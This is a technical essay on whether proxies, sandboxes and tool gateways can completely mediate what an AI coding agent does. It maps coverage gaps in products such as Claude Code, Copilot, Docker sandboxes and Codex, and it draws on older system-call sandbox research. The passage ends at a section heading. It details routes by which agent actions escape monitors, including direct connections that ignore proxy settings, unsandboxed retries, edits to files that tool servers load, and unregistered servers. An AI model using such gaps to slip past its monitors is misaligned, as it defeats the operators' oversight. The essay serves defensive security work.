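# Can a proxy fully mediate what a capable AI agent does?

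## What would it mean for a proxy to mediate everything an agent does?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Companies give agents access to shells, source code, mailboxes and databases. Many also place a proxy between the agent and these resources. A proxy is a program that can inspect, change, block or record each request that passes through it.

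The most a proxy could achieve is complete mediation, a fifty-year-old term in computer security for the requirement that a system check every access to every protected object. Whether a proxy can meet this requirement for a capable agent depends a good deal on what counts as an action and where the proxy sits.

### From tool call to effect

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The software around the model, usually called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one turn.

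A tool call is a short piece of structured text. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog prints a complete example, a web request that names the method ("tools/call"), the tool ("search") and one argument ("otters"). Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own", so some other program has to turn the text into a search.

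An effect is a change outside the model that someone cares about, such as a deleted file, a payment or data sent to another party. A tool call may reveal little about its effects. For example, a call that runs a script has whatever effects the script has, but contains little more than the script's name. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) bases a defence for coding agents on this distinction between announced and actual actions. Its opening example is a third-party tool that is supposed to check whether a code patch is well formed. It does, but it also deletes a system file. The tool's name, description and output all look right, so someone reading the transcript would have no reason to object.

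The call also doesn't show the agent's purpose. *EPISTEME* (2026) treats this as the basic weakness of permission rules and logs, and proposes a harness that blocks a command until the model declares what kind of action it intends. The harness then compares the declaration with the observed effects.

Tool calls also differ in where they run. According to Anthropic, the customer's own application runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run web search, web fetching and some code execution, and usually finish before the response reaches the customer. When that happens, a proxy on the customer's network receives a record of the action too late to stop it. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the built-in shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

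### One test run at four layers

Engineers usually intercept an agent at one of four places. We can compare them using a harmless instruction that coding agents routinely carry out, "run the project's test suite."

At the tool layer, the proxy sits between the harness and the tools. For MCP, this proxy is a gateway. In an ordinary MCP call, as Microsoft described it in April 2026, the client fetches a list of tool names, descriptions and parameters from a server, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the request, and the server executes it. The protocol has no built-in step for checking whether the agent is allowed to make the call, so the gateway adds one. Docker's gateway also runs the tool servers, in isolated containers.

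The tool layer receives one line of text from the test run, containing the name of the shell tool and the command that starts the tests. The proxy can allow or refuse that line, but it cannot allow the run and refuse a single file deletion inside it, because the deletion never arrives as a request. Some tool-layer traffic also escapes inspection. AWS lets customers attach their own code to check replies that pass through its gateway, but its documentation says that some kinds of message, including progress updates and log messages, go straight to the client without that check.

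A network proxy sits between the machine and the outside world. The test run may send no traffic through it, or may make a few connections, for example to download a missing dependency or call a live service that one of the tests uses. Joos and Pradel point out that encryption hides the contents, so fetching a package and sending stolen data to a stranger's server both look like a connection to some address on the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The usual remedy is TLS termination, in which the proxy decrypts the connection, reads the request and encrypts it again. This reveals the full web address and body of each request, but nothing about local files or about tests that start a small server and connect to it on the same machine.

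The system call interface is further down. A program cannot open a file, start another program or make a connection by itself. It has to request each of these from the operating system kernel through a system call. One test run produces thousands of system calls, as the interpreter starts, loads its libraries, reads the source files and writes temporary ones. AgentBouncer has the Linux kernel pass it every system call that concerns files, execution, the network or processes, and wait for its decision. Joos and Pradel counted an average of 28,167 decisions over a complete coding task, of which running tests is only a part. A fixed list of 60 permissions settled almost 97 percent of them and remembered decisions settled nearly all the rest, which left about eight per task for a language model to judge. In one case, a test tried to write a file to a temporary folder. The model allowed it and,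 predicting that more files would follow, extended the permission to the whole folder.

At this level, a proxy can refuse one deletion and let the rest of the test run continue; the program that attempted the deletion gets an ordinary permission error. But it is hard to tell what each operation is for. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool that filters events inside the kernel, describes a semantic gap between what an agent is trying to do and the many low-level events that result. AgentBouncer narrows this gap by giving its judge the user's task, the current tool call and the model's stated reason for the call. AgentBouncer also needs a network proxy, because the system call that opens a connection doesn't show the contents of an encrypted request.

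The last place is the boundary of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains the agent, its tools and everything they start. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, put their monitor on the host, where the virtual machine's file and network traffic comes out. They model each thing that crosses as an event

$$e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)$$

where $ch$ is the channel (files, network, or the control channel to the user), $dir$ the direction, $op$ the operation, $obj$ the path or destination, and $v$ the content. The tuple has no slot for the cause. A tool call and a script that the agent wrote a minute ago produce the same kind of event, so the agent gains nothing by switching from one to the other. From the test run the monitor receives reads of the project's files, writes back into the project folder and any outgoing requests. Temporary files that the tests create and throw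 away inside the machine never cross the boundary, and KAIROS counts them as part of the agent.

The layers that show an agent's actions most precisely show the least about their purpose. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that a system call has a fixed binary format and specified side effects, whereas a tool's meaning is expressed in natural language. Its example is an agent that reads "clean up old records" as permission for a mass deletion. A reviewer at the tool layer would at least see the phrase alongside the deletion request, while a reviewer of the system calls would see exactly what was deleted but not the phrase. Researchers have since measured how much the choice of layer changes what a defence catches, but the test run alone already shows some of the difference.

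### What the 1970s asked for

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. The threat was a user with legitimate access whose program took over the operating system. An agent with a shell is in much the same position as that user, because it has real permissions and it writes and runs code that nobody has reviewed.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended organising the defence around a reference monitor. The monitor enforces a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a program; each column is an object, such as a file or a device; and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. The mechanism that implements the monitor checks every reference against the table, and Anderson attaches three requirements to it:

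- It must be tamper proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Anderson's gloss on this is stricter than the phrase: if the system has to suspend checking for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and small.
- It must be so small that people can analyse and test it and be sure that they have left nothing out. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

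Anderson then applies the test to GCOS III, a commercial operating system from Honeywell. Its hardware register resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own memory, but it was not always invoked. Programs needed the system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the check switched off. If we count the supervisor as part of the monitor, the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. The system was not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken into it.

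The same reasoning applies to agent proxies. A system's trusted computing base comprises all the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold, and every exemption adds to it. Hempel and colleagues include the isolation layer, the monitor and the host in theirs. Joos and Pradel trust the kernel, the installed system tools, the harness and the company that serves the model. Even if a proxy is only a few hundred lines long, the trusted computing base is large if the proxy relies on a general-purpose kernel to send it traffic. Anderson's concept also rests on assumptions, including reliable user identification, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware.

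Saltzer and Schroeder named complete mediation three years later in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they listed it among eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They say the principle also applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is awkward when an agent works with its user's own credentials. They also call for scepticism about remembered checks, since authority can change after the system stores the answer. AgentBouncer depends on remembered checks for speed, and Joos and Pradel found that these checks wrongly allowed access to a critical resource in 2 of 340 test attacks.

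Saltzer and Schroeder also picture an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A proxy is the guard. It usually doesn't provide the wall, and without one it controls only those who choose to use the door. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states explicitly that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, which isolation has to ensure.

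Recent writing sometimes uses "mediation" more loosely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as presence, meaning that the system observes an action and evaluates the policy, usually without making the agent wait. It reserves "enforcement" for blocking or changing something. By that definition, a system could mediate every action and stop none of them, whereas in the older sense an access has to wait for the guard's decision.

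### Five conditions

In the simplest guard that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a piece of hardware sits between the processor and the memory and holds two numbers, the start and the length of the region that a program may use. It checks that the address in each request falls inside that region. The address is a number, so the guard and the memory cannot interpret it differently, and the guard needs no other information about the request to apply the rule. Every request must also pass through the guard before it reaches the memory, because there is no other path. An agent's proxy handles commands, web requests and file contents, and its designers have to secure each of these advantages separately. For a proxy to control an effect, five things have to be true.

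1. **Every route to the effect passes through the proxy.** This is Anderson's "always invoked". Hempel and colleagues make it an explicit assumption: the channels that KAIROS monitors are the only ones out of the virtual machine. AgentBouncer enforces it for network traffic, by having the kernel refuse every connection except those to the network proxy and those that stay on the same machine.

2. **The proxy interprets each request as the receiver will.** File paths, web addresses and shell commands can each have several spellings. If the proxy and the receiving program disagree about one, the proxy approves one action and the receiver performs another.

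3. **What the proxy has seen is enough to decide the rule.** Hempel and colleagues give the case of an agent that, while setting up a project, installs a small script for the version control system to run at every commit. Honest setup guides ask for this, and so might an attacker. The difference appears only when the script runs, so a monitor that must answer at once will either break legitimate work or let the attack in. A related limit is memory of earlier steps: as of April 2026 the Microsoft toolkit judged each tool call alone and did not connect a series of permitted calls that together did harm.

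4. **The decision comes before the effect.** *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) writes the order out. The relevant part of the world is in state $s_k$ and the agent proposes tool call $t_k$. The monitor suspends execution, predicts the next state, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, and applies the policy $\Pi$ to the prediction. If $\Pi(s'_{k+1})$ comes out as "block", the state stays at $s_k$ and the agent receives an explanation; otherwise the tool runs. The prediction is only as good as $\Delta$, and a tool that does more than it advertises leads to a state that nobody predicted. Some monitors react afterwards instead. When Joos and Pradel ran one against the dishonest patch checker, it recognised the deletion correctly and killed the process, and the file was already gone.

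5. **The agent cannot alter or disable the proxy.** This is "tamper proof" again, and it has to extend to the proxy's rules and stored decisions. AgentBouncer runs the agent's tools in a container separate from itself. KAIROS keeps its monitor on the host, outside the virtual machine.

The five conditions don't include Anderson's requirement of smallness, because that requirement concerns how anyone comes to know that the conditions hold.

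KAIROS shows that meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action must decide early, when it has seen little. KAIROS also lets the monitor defer the decision. It applies a file change to a copy that only the agent can see, or holds back an outgoing request, while the agent continues working. The monitor can then decide with more evidence, but still before the action takes effect. If the agent needs the real response to a request before it can continue, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor can't defer and must decide before sending the request.

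### Full mediation of what?

Coverage is the share of routes from the agent to a given effect that pass through the monitor. If $R(E)$ is the set of routes to effect $E$, and $R_m(E)$ the subset that the monitor controls, then

$$C(E) = \frac{|R_m(E)|}{|R(E)|}$$

and coverage is full over a list of effects when $C(E) = 1$ for every effect on the list. Full mediation needs that plus the other four conditions. The fraction is easy to misread as a probability. A monitor with 49 of 50 routes under control does not stop 98 percent of attempts, because an agent that keeps trying after a refusal may well end up on the fiftieth route.

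A coverage figure has no meaning without the list of effects it refers to. For example, if a machine's kernel refuses all outgoing connections except those made through a network proxy, the proxy has full coverage of "data leaves this machine over the network" but zero coverage of "the project's files disappear". Both could happen within the same second of the test run, and a vendor who says the proxy mediates everything hasn't told the buyer whether it mediates file deletion.

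A revision to *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows how much a count of mediated paths can change. Son built an operating system whose kernel checks agents' tool calls, and the paper's first version reported that all 123 paths from agent to system were mediated. The July 2026 version withdraws that figure and lists 59 paths: 43 go through a check, 10 only read information or touch nothing that the policy governs, and 6 reach real resources with no check. Coverage is therefore 73 percent of all listed paths, or 88 percent without the 10. Neither figure describes the whole kernel, which the paper places outside its claim.

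Saltzer and Schroeder explain why we can't establish that a proxy mediates everything an agent does. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it requires showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. A claim limited to a written list of effects doesn't cover everything, but someone can check it entry by entry.

Hempel and colleagues come close to publishing such a list. They guarantee that every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, but they exclude escape from the virtual machine, covert channels (ways of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing), loss of service, and harm done by the text of the agent's answer alone. They also treat the connection to the company that serves the model as internal to the agent, because they assume the company does not work with the attacker. Everything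 the agent reads can travel over that connection. A firm mainly worried about its source code reaching the model provider would have to put that effect on its own list, and KAIROS would not cover it unless the model also ran inside the virtual machine.

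## What do today's agent proxies cover, and what do they leave outside?

Calculating an exact coverage fraction requires counting every route from the agent to an effect, which is infeasible in a real system because any program the agent starts may start others. Checking whether coverage is full requires only a graph. Its points are the agent, the components it can use and the effects, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever the first can trigger the second. If a path still leads from the agent to an effect after the proxy and its arrows are removed, the proxy does not fully cover that effect.

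In symbols, let $G$ be the graph, $a$ the agent, $p$ the proxy and $e$ an effect that the agent can reach. Then

$$C(e) = 1 \iff \text{no path leads from } a \text{ to } e \text{ in } G - p$$

In graph theory, a set of points that separates two others in this way is a vertex cut. If a system has several monitors, the test removes all of them at once.

### A graph with seven points

Here is a small coding agent with one network proxy.

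| Point | What it stands for | Its arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A | the agent | S, W, T |
| S | shell commands | P, D |
| W | a built-in tool that fetches web pages | N |
| T | a tool server on the same machine | N, D |
| P | the network proxy | N |
| N | effect: data reaches an outside server | |
| D | effect: the project's files disappear | |

Three routes lead to N: A→S→P→N, A→W→N and A→T→N. Only the first passes through the proxy (P), so coverage of N is one third, and if we delete P, the agent can still reach N through W or T. Coverage of D is zero because neither A→S→D nor A→T→D passes through the proxy.

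Suppose an engineer routes the traffic of W and T through the proxy, replacing W→N and T→N with W→P and T→P. Deleting P then leaves no path to N, so the proxy fully covers N. Its coverage of D is unchanged.

Suppose instead that the engineer redirects only W and forbids the agent to call the tool server. This removes A→T and makes the drawing look safe, but if shell commands can edit a file that the tool server loads, the drawing is missing an arrow S→T. The path A→S→T→N is then open, and it begins with an ordinary file write.

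Leaving an arrow out of the drawing can only make coverage look better than it is, so a claim of full coverage is only as reliable as the search for arrows that supports it. The test also checks only the first of the five conditions.

### A setting, or the only way out

Instructing an agent to stay on the approved route is the weakest way to keep it there, because the instruction doesn't close any other routes. Microsoft tested safety instructions alone on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent.

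A more common method is to set environment variables, named values that programs can look up when they start, to the proxy's address. Many programs read these variables and send their web traffic through the proxy. This adds the arrow S→P but leaves the direct arrow S→N. A program that ignores the variables, perhaps because its author never supported them, still connects directly. The proxy's log omits that connection but still looks complete, because it contains everything the proxy received. OpenAI described an early experimental Windows version of Codex that cut off the network by overriding the proxy variables and replacing common network tools with stub programs. The block therefore relied on programs reading the variables or calling those tools.

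The alternative is to remove the direct route, S→N. Programs then use the environment variables only to find the proxy, and a program that ignores them can't reach the network. Removing the route matters for complete mediation because, while it exists, whether traffic reaches the proxy depends on each program, and an agent with a shell can write its own programs. In that case, the operator can truthfully claim to check only the traffic that reaches the proxy, not everything the agent sends.

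Coder's *Agent Firewall* documentation (May 2026) compares two modes of a product that restricts agents in development workspaces. The default mode puts the agent in its own network and intercepts its traffic whether or not the program cooperates. Coder rates this mode's resistance to bypass as strong and says it works with any application. The other mode needs fewer privileges, so it can run on hosts that forbid the default, but Coder rates its resistance as medium and says it has no control over UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first opening a connection. Coder marks control of traffic other than TCP, the protocol behind most web connections, as still in progress even for the default mode.

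### Claude Code and the Copilot firewall

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for shell commands that is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, the sandbox controls network access with a proxy that runs outside it on the same machine. Claude Code uses environment variables to direct programs to the proxy, which compares the hostname of each connection with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, and a command that tries to reach a new host waits for a decision. On Linux, each command starts in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that the kernel keeps apart from the machine's own, with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, the system's Seatbelt framework blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.

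Programs that ignore the proxy environment variables, such as plain SSH (a tool for logging in to other machines) and most database drivers, cannot connect even to a host on the allowed list. This is inconvenient for developers, but it is good evidence that direct connections are blocked. The same limits apply to every process that a sandboxed command starts, so without the proxy, shell commands inside the sandbox have no ordinary network path to an outside server.

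Claude Code's sandbox does not cover every way that data can leave the machine. The built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files and for fetching and searching the web run outside it, and permission rules govern them instead. A sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore does not stop the file-reading tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. In its September 2026 guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont warns that shell commands and the built-in tools can reach the same files, and that "a control that covers one path does not automatically cover the other."

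Hooks (commands a user sets to run automatically at certain moments) and local tool servers are even less constrained, because they run with the user's full access, as do plugin monitors and several small helper programs. Permission rules check the agent's calls to tools on a local server, but not what the server then does in its own process, which Anthropic describes as running unconstrained on the host.

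Commands can also run outside the sandbox in two intended ways. First, a user can list commands that should always run outside it, which Anthropic suggests for tools such as Docker that do not work inside. Second, when a command fails in the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. In manual mode the user has to approve the retry, unless an existing rule already allows the command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without approval. Administrators can switch these retries off. The mode that skips prompts also makes the proxy let unlisted hosts through, unless someone has made the list strict. Traffic still passes through the proxy, so coverage is the same, but the proxy allows nearly everything.

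Anthropic has removed the arrow from S to T in the seven-point example, at least for Claude Code's own configuration. Sandboxed commands cannot write to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings, hooks and tool servers, even in folders where they can otherwise write. Anthropic's reason is that a command able to edit those files could grant itself permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox. The protection is part of the sandbox's file restrictions, so a user who turns those off and keeps only the network rules restores the arrow.

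Anthropic's list of what its sandbox does not cover has grown. *Sandboxing*, the May 2026 version of the same documentation, listed only the file tools and computer use (where the model controls the user's screen). The October version adds the web tools, hooks, local tool servers, plugin monitors and helper programs. The May text did say that sandboxing applied only to shell commands, so a careful reader could have worked out the rest, but anyone who relied on its list of exceptions would have missed several routes outside the sandbox.

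A simple fix is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine, or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. File tools, servers and hooks are then behind the same boundary as the shell. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. Anthropic's example container has a firewall that denies traffic by default, but Claude Code can start without a container, so a company that wants every developer to use one has to enforce that with other tools.

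GitHub's firewall for Copilot, its coding agent, has a similar scope. In the documentation of August 2026, GitHub gives three limits:

- The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not apply to MCP servers, or to the setup steps that a repository's owner has configured.
- It works only inside the GitHub Actions appliance, the environment in which GitHub runs the agent's jobs.
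- Sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

GitHub concludes that the firewall protects against common scenarios but "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution."

An operator can map the first two limits as routes around the firewall and do something about them. The third concerns traffic that the firewall is supposed to cover, and GitHub does not say what route that traffic takes around it. It is prudent to assume that even the shell route is not fully covered. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. This helps people find destinations that the agent legitimately needs, but it cannot reveal traffic that never passed through the firewall.

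### Docker's sandboxes and Codex

Docker isolates the whole agent. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, in which the agent has administrator rights. Docker's *Isolation layers*, as it stood in early December 2026, describes two proxies on the host. One handles programs that honour proxy settings. The other, a transparent proxy, intercepts the remaining connections without the program's cooperation. Together they enforce the network policy on all outbound TCP traffic. UDP is off by default, the sandbox blocks ICMP (the protocol behind "ping"), and name lookups go through an internal resolver that also enforces the policy. This is about as close as current products come to fully mediating the data that leaves a virtual machine over the network.

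Most of the remaining arrows don't involve the network. If the user shares a project folder directly, the agent's edits and deletions appear on the host immediately, and Docker says no boundary separates the agent from the host in that folder. Some of those files, such as build scripts and Git hooks (scripts that the version control system Git starts automatically), run with the developer's own permissions when the developer next builds or commits. This path runs from the agent through a file and an unsuspecting developer to the effect, so a complete graph needs a point for the developer. Docker advises reviewing the changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

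Docker's clone mode blocks both of these paths. It mounts the repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy, and the agent's changes stay in that copy until the developer fetches them. The agent can still read everything in the repository folder, including credential files that Git ignores.

By default, Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent, a helper program that holds private keys and signs requests with them. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature. This is an open route if the list of effects to control includes signing in the user's name. Local tool servers are another open route, because they run on the host even when the sandboxed agent calls them through Docker's gateway. Docker tells users to treat these servers as trusted host integrations, which in Anderson's terms puts them inside the trusted computing base.

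Codex starts from the opposite end. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, dated here by its June 2026 text, says that commands on the user's machine have no network access by default and can write only to the active workspace. An effect with no routes needs no proxy. The proxy becomes relevant when a user turns the network on, and it is a separate setting that is off by default. This gives three cases:

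- With the network off and the proxy on, the network stays off and the proxy does nothing.
- With the network on and the proxy off, commands have unrestricted direct access.
- With both on, the configured policy constrains outbound traffic, and it permits no outside destination until the user adds one.

Users can easily end up in the middle case by accident. If a build needs one download, the user turns on the network, the build works, and nothing prompts them to look for a second switch.

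OpenAI says the rules apply to scripts, programs and subprocesses that commands start. Other tools take different routes. Web search by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, without connecting live to the site. Calls to apps and MCP tools go through approvals, and Codex always asks for approval if a tool's own description labels it destructive. That works if the label is accurate, but Joos and Pradel's dishonest patch checker carried no such label.

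The cloud version of Codex runs each job in two phases. The setup phase comes first and has network access for installing dependencies. OpenAI then removes the configured secrets before the agent starts, so they aren't there for it to misuse. The agent phase runs offline by default.

### Gateways, and a monitor that assumes its coverage

A tool gateway intercepts different arrows in the seven-point graph than a network proxy does. The April 2026 version of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit sits between an MCP client and the tool servers. It applies fixed rules to each call before it runs, scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspects the replies. In the graph, it would be a new point between A and T.

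If the engineer installs the gateway on A→T and redirects the web tool through P, the two monitors together fully cover N, provided that shell commands cannot influence the tool server. This is because removing both monitors leaves the agent with only S and W, and neither reaches N by itself. However, the gateway controls only what the agent asks of T, not what T does with its own network connection.

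It also needs a record that T exists. Microsoft rates its own coverage of "shadow" servers (unregistered servers that turn up in the agent's environment) as partial, and discovery controls for them are on its roadmap. A gateway that handles every registered server correctly can still miss the agent's calls to an unregistered one.

Academic designs tend to assume such routes away. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), an MCP proxy that records where the data in each tool call came from. ARM can refuse a call that depends on an untrusted source, even if the data passed through several harmless-looking tools first. It also treats a refusal as an event that may influence the next call, since an agent can learn something from a refusal.

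Chinaei claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. Chinaei argues that mediation is complete because ARM is the only proxy between the client and the tool servers, so no other path exists under the paper's deployment model. Chinaei later says this depends on every tool call going through the proxy, which is "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee."

This admission limits the main theorem more than it may appear to. Under the theorem, no causal path leads from an untrusted source to an "allow" verdict on a privileged tool call without meeting at least one check. But ARM issues the verdicts, and an action that takes another route never receives one, so the theorem would still hold if that action caused harm. Chinaei also ran three constructed attacks against two versions of the monitor. The full version blocked all three, and a simpler one that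 used only the call history missed all three. The comparison fairly tests ARM's record of where data came from, but it provides no information about coverage because every attack reached the proxy as a tool call.

ARM's list of privileged operations includes running code. When ARM approves such a call, the code may have its own routes to files and the network, so whether the assumption holds depends on how the code is confined. Hempel and colleagues make a comparable assumption for KAIROS, but at the boundary of a virtual machine, where the ways out are few and engineers have studied them for a long time. The assumption is much harder to defend for a machine on which developers install a new tool server every week.

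### Checking that no other path exists

To replace the assumption with evidence, an operator can start by listing, for each effect that matters, every component that could cause it and where that component runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (September 2026) likewise advises setting network rules according to where each tool connection runs. Docker already lists what crosses the virtual machine's boundary in each direction, so its users can start from that list.

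Even a good list needs checking against the actual installation. Docker's security page of November 2026 is inconsistent about a folder of shared agent skills (reusable instructions and scripts) that sandboxes mount from the host. According to one passage, the folder is read-only by default, but according to another, it is read-write unless the user opts out. If the second is right, one sandboxed agent can change scripts that another will run.

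The inventory should also record who can add routes from the agent to the outside. GitHub lets repository administrators add permitted destinations unless the organisation forbids it. In Claude Code, a company can lock the list of network domains, but Anthropic says it cannot lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so developers can extend that list in their own settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, from May 2026, describes requirements for Codex that users cannot override, which can restrict the MCP servers they enable.

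Every inventory will have gaps, and the default setting determines whether anyone notices them. If access is denied by default, a forgotten destination breaks a build and somebody complains, whereas if access is allowed, the route stays open and nobody hears about it. According to the March 2026 text of Docker's *Network policies*, new sandboxes permitted all web traffic except to private and local addresses. Docker's newer default denies everything that no rule allows, although Docker noted in August that accounts from before the change keep the permissive setting. The University of Cambridge tells its engineers to start from a restrictive profile and widen it project by project.

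If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead, and anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should do that.

Some tests check that blocked routes really fail. A community workshop by Collabnix (July 2026) has participants try three destinations from inside a Docker sandbox: one that a rule allows, one that a rule denies and one that no rule mentions. The allowed request gets a reply from the destination's own server, which shows that it got out. For the other two, the proxy returns an error and the destination never receives a connection. Including the unlisted destination is useful because it tests the default.

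This exercise shows that the proxy applies its rules to traffic that reaches it. To show that traffic has no other way out, the operator also has to test with a program that does not use the proxy. Anthropic describes the errors that each kind of program gets inside Claude Code's sandbox. A program that uses the proxy and asks for a forbidden host may get a 403, the web's standard "forbidden" code. A program that tries to connect directly gets a network error, such as "network is unreachable". A claim of complete mediation needs both results, the first as evidence that the proxy enforces its policy and the second as evidence that there is no direct route out.

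The test's result depends on where it starts. Commands that a user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have the agent run the test commands and to decline any offer to retry them outside it. Codex has a command that runs a program of the user's choice in its sandbox. The operator should repeat the test from every component in the inventory, because a result from the shell is no evidence about a tool server. The operator should also repeat it after updates. One recent version of Claude Code, for example, stopped a project's settings from re-enabling the unsandboxed retry after a user had turned it off.

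A failed connection shows that one route is closed. Confidence that no other route is open still depends on the inventory of routes and on a default that blocks any route the inventory missed.

The products compare as follows, each in the newest version of its maker's documents.

| Product and date of text | What meets a check | What does not | The maker's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code shell sandbox, Anthropic, October 2026 | Network traffic of sandboxed shell commands, at the proxy; their file access, at the operating system | Hooks, the internal actions of local tool servers, helper programs; built-in tools follow separate permission rules | "not a complete isolation boundary" |
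| Copilot agent firewall, GitHub, August 2026 | Internet requests by processes started through the shell tool | MCP servers, setup steps, anything outside the GitHub Actions appliance | Protection for common scenarios; sophisticated attacks may bypass it |
| Docker Sandboxes, Docker, December 2026 | All outbound TCP traffic from the virtual machine; name lookups | Edits to a directly shared folder, signatures from the forwarded SSH agent, the internal actions of local tool servers | The virtual machine is the main boundary; local tool servers count as trusted |
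| Codex on the user's machine, OpenAI, June 2026 | Traffic of commands and their subprocesses, if the user has enabled both network and proxy | All command traffic, if the network is on and the proxy off; app and MCP calls use approvals instead | Hostname checks are best-effort; add controls at a lower layer if hostile name servers are a concern |
| Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft, April 2026 | Each call to a registered tool server, and the reply | Some unregistered servers; harmful sequences of permitted calls | 7 of 10 listed MCP risks fully covered, 3 partly |
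| Agent Firewall, Coder, May 2026 | Web requests from the confined agent process | UDP in the weaker mode | Bypass resistance "strong" in one mode, "medium" in the other |

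## What did earlier system call sandboxes teach about interception?

In the mid-1990s, researchers began to confine programs by system call interposition, in which an added program checks their system calls before the kernel carries them out. Over the next decade, they published detailed accounts of their own mistakes. Those accounts apply directly to a sandbox around an agent's shell commands, because it guards the same interface. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) list Seatbelt, the macOS framework that Claude Code relies on, among current interposition methods. A proxy for tool calls or web traffic guards a different interface, so a lesson from the old sandboxes applies to it only if the same mechanism is at work.

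### Why Janus checked system calls

In 1996, web browsers passed documents they couldn't display to helper programs. A PostScript file, for example, went to Ghostscript, which was more than 60,000 lines long and let code inside the document access the user's files. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) assumed that an attacker could send a document that took over the helper, and looked for a way to limit the damage.

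Goldberg and colleagues considered several other places for the defence. Rewriting every helper program was too much work. The operating system's access rules protected users from one another but didn't protect a user's files from a program that the same user had started. A network proxy would have had to understand every file format and remove anything dangerous, and they thought a proxy that complex would be untrustworthy. Changing the kernel required an administrator, and a bug in the new kernel code could expose the whole machine.

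Intercepting system calls avoided these drawbacks. A program can change its own memory freely, but it needs a system call to affect anything else. A monitor at the system call interface could confine existing programs without changing them, and it needed no PostScript-specific code.

Janus, the resulting sandbox, had about 2,100 lines of code and used a tracing facility that the Solaris operating system provided for debugging. It allowed only the system calls that a rule explicitly permitted. It checked calls that opened files but let all reads and writes through, because a program can only read from or write to something it has already opened. Janus therefore did not have to intercept the most frequent calls, and Goldberg and colleagues measured no significant slowdown in Ghostscript or a video player.

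The Janus sandbox had two problems that are familiar from agent sandboxes. On Solaris, it could refuse a system call only by making the call appear interrupted, and some programs retry interrupted calls. Janus therefore killed any program that made the same refused call 100 times in a row. The other problem was forcing programs to use a proxy. Janus set an environment variable that pointed programs to a filtering proxy for the screen, and it refused connections to any other display. A program that ignored the variable couldn't draw anything. Claude Code's sandbox similarly blocks network access for programs that ignore its proxy.

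### The path of one file access

The second version of Janus moved the interception into a small kernel module and left the decisions to an ordinary process, the monitor. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes what happens when a sandboxed program asks to open a file:

1. The program makes the system call, and control passes to the kernel.
2. The Janus module recognises the call as sensitive and takes over.
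3. The module puts the program to sleep and notifies the monitor.
4. The monitor asks the module for the details, compares them with the policy and sends back its decision.
5. If the monitor allows the call, the kernel carries it out as usual. Otherwise the program receives an error.

In step 4 the monitor checks a file name, and in step 5 the kernel looks up that name and opens whatever it finds. The design works only if both arrive at the same file. This is hard to guarantee because a system call doesn't contain all the information needed to judge it. According to the MIT notes, the meaning of a file name can depend on the program's current directory, and the meaning of a memory address can depend on what the program has stored there. A program refers to an open file by a number called a descriptor, which can be interpreted only with the kernel's table of open files.

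### Garfinkel's five classes of failure

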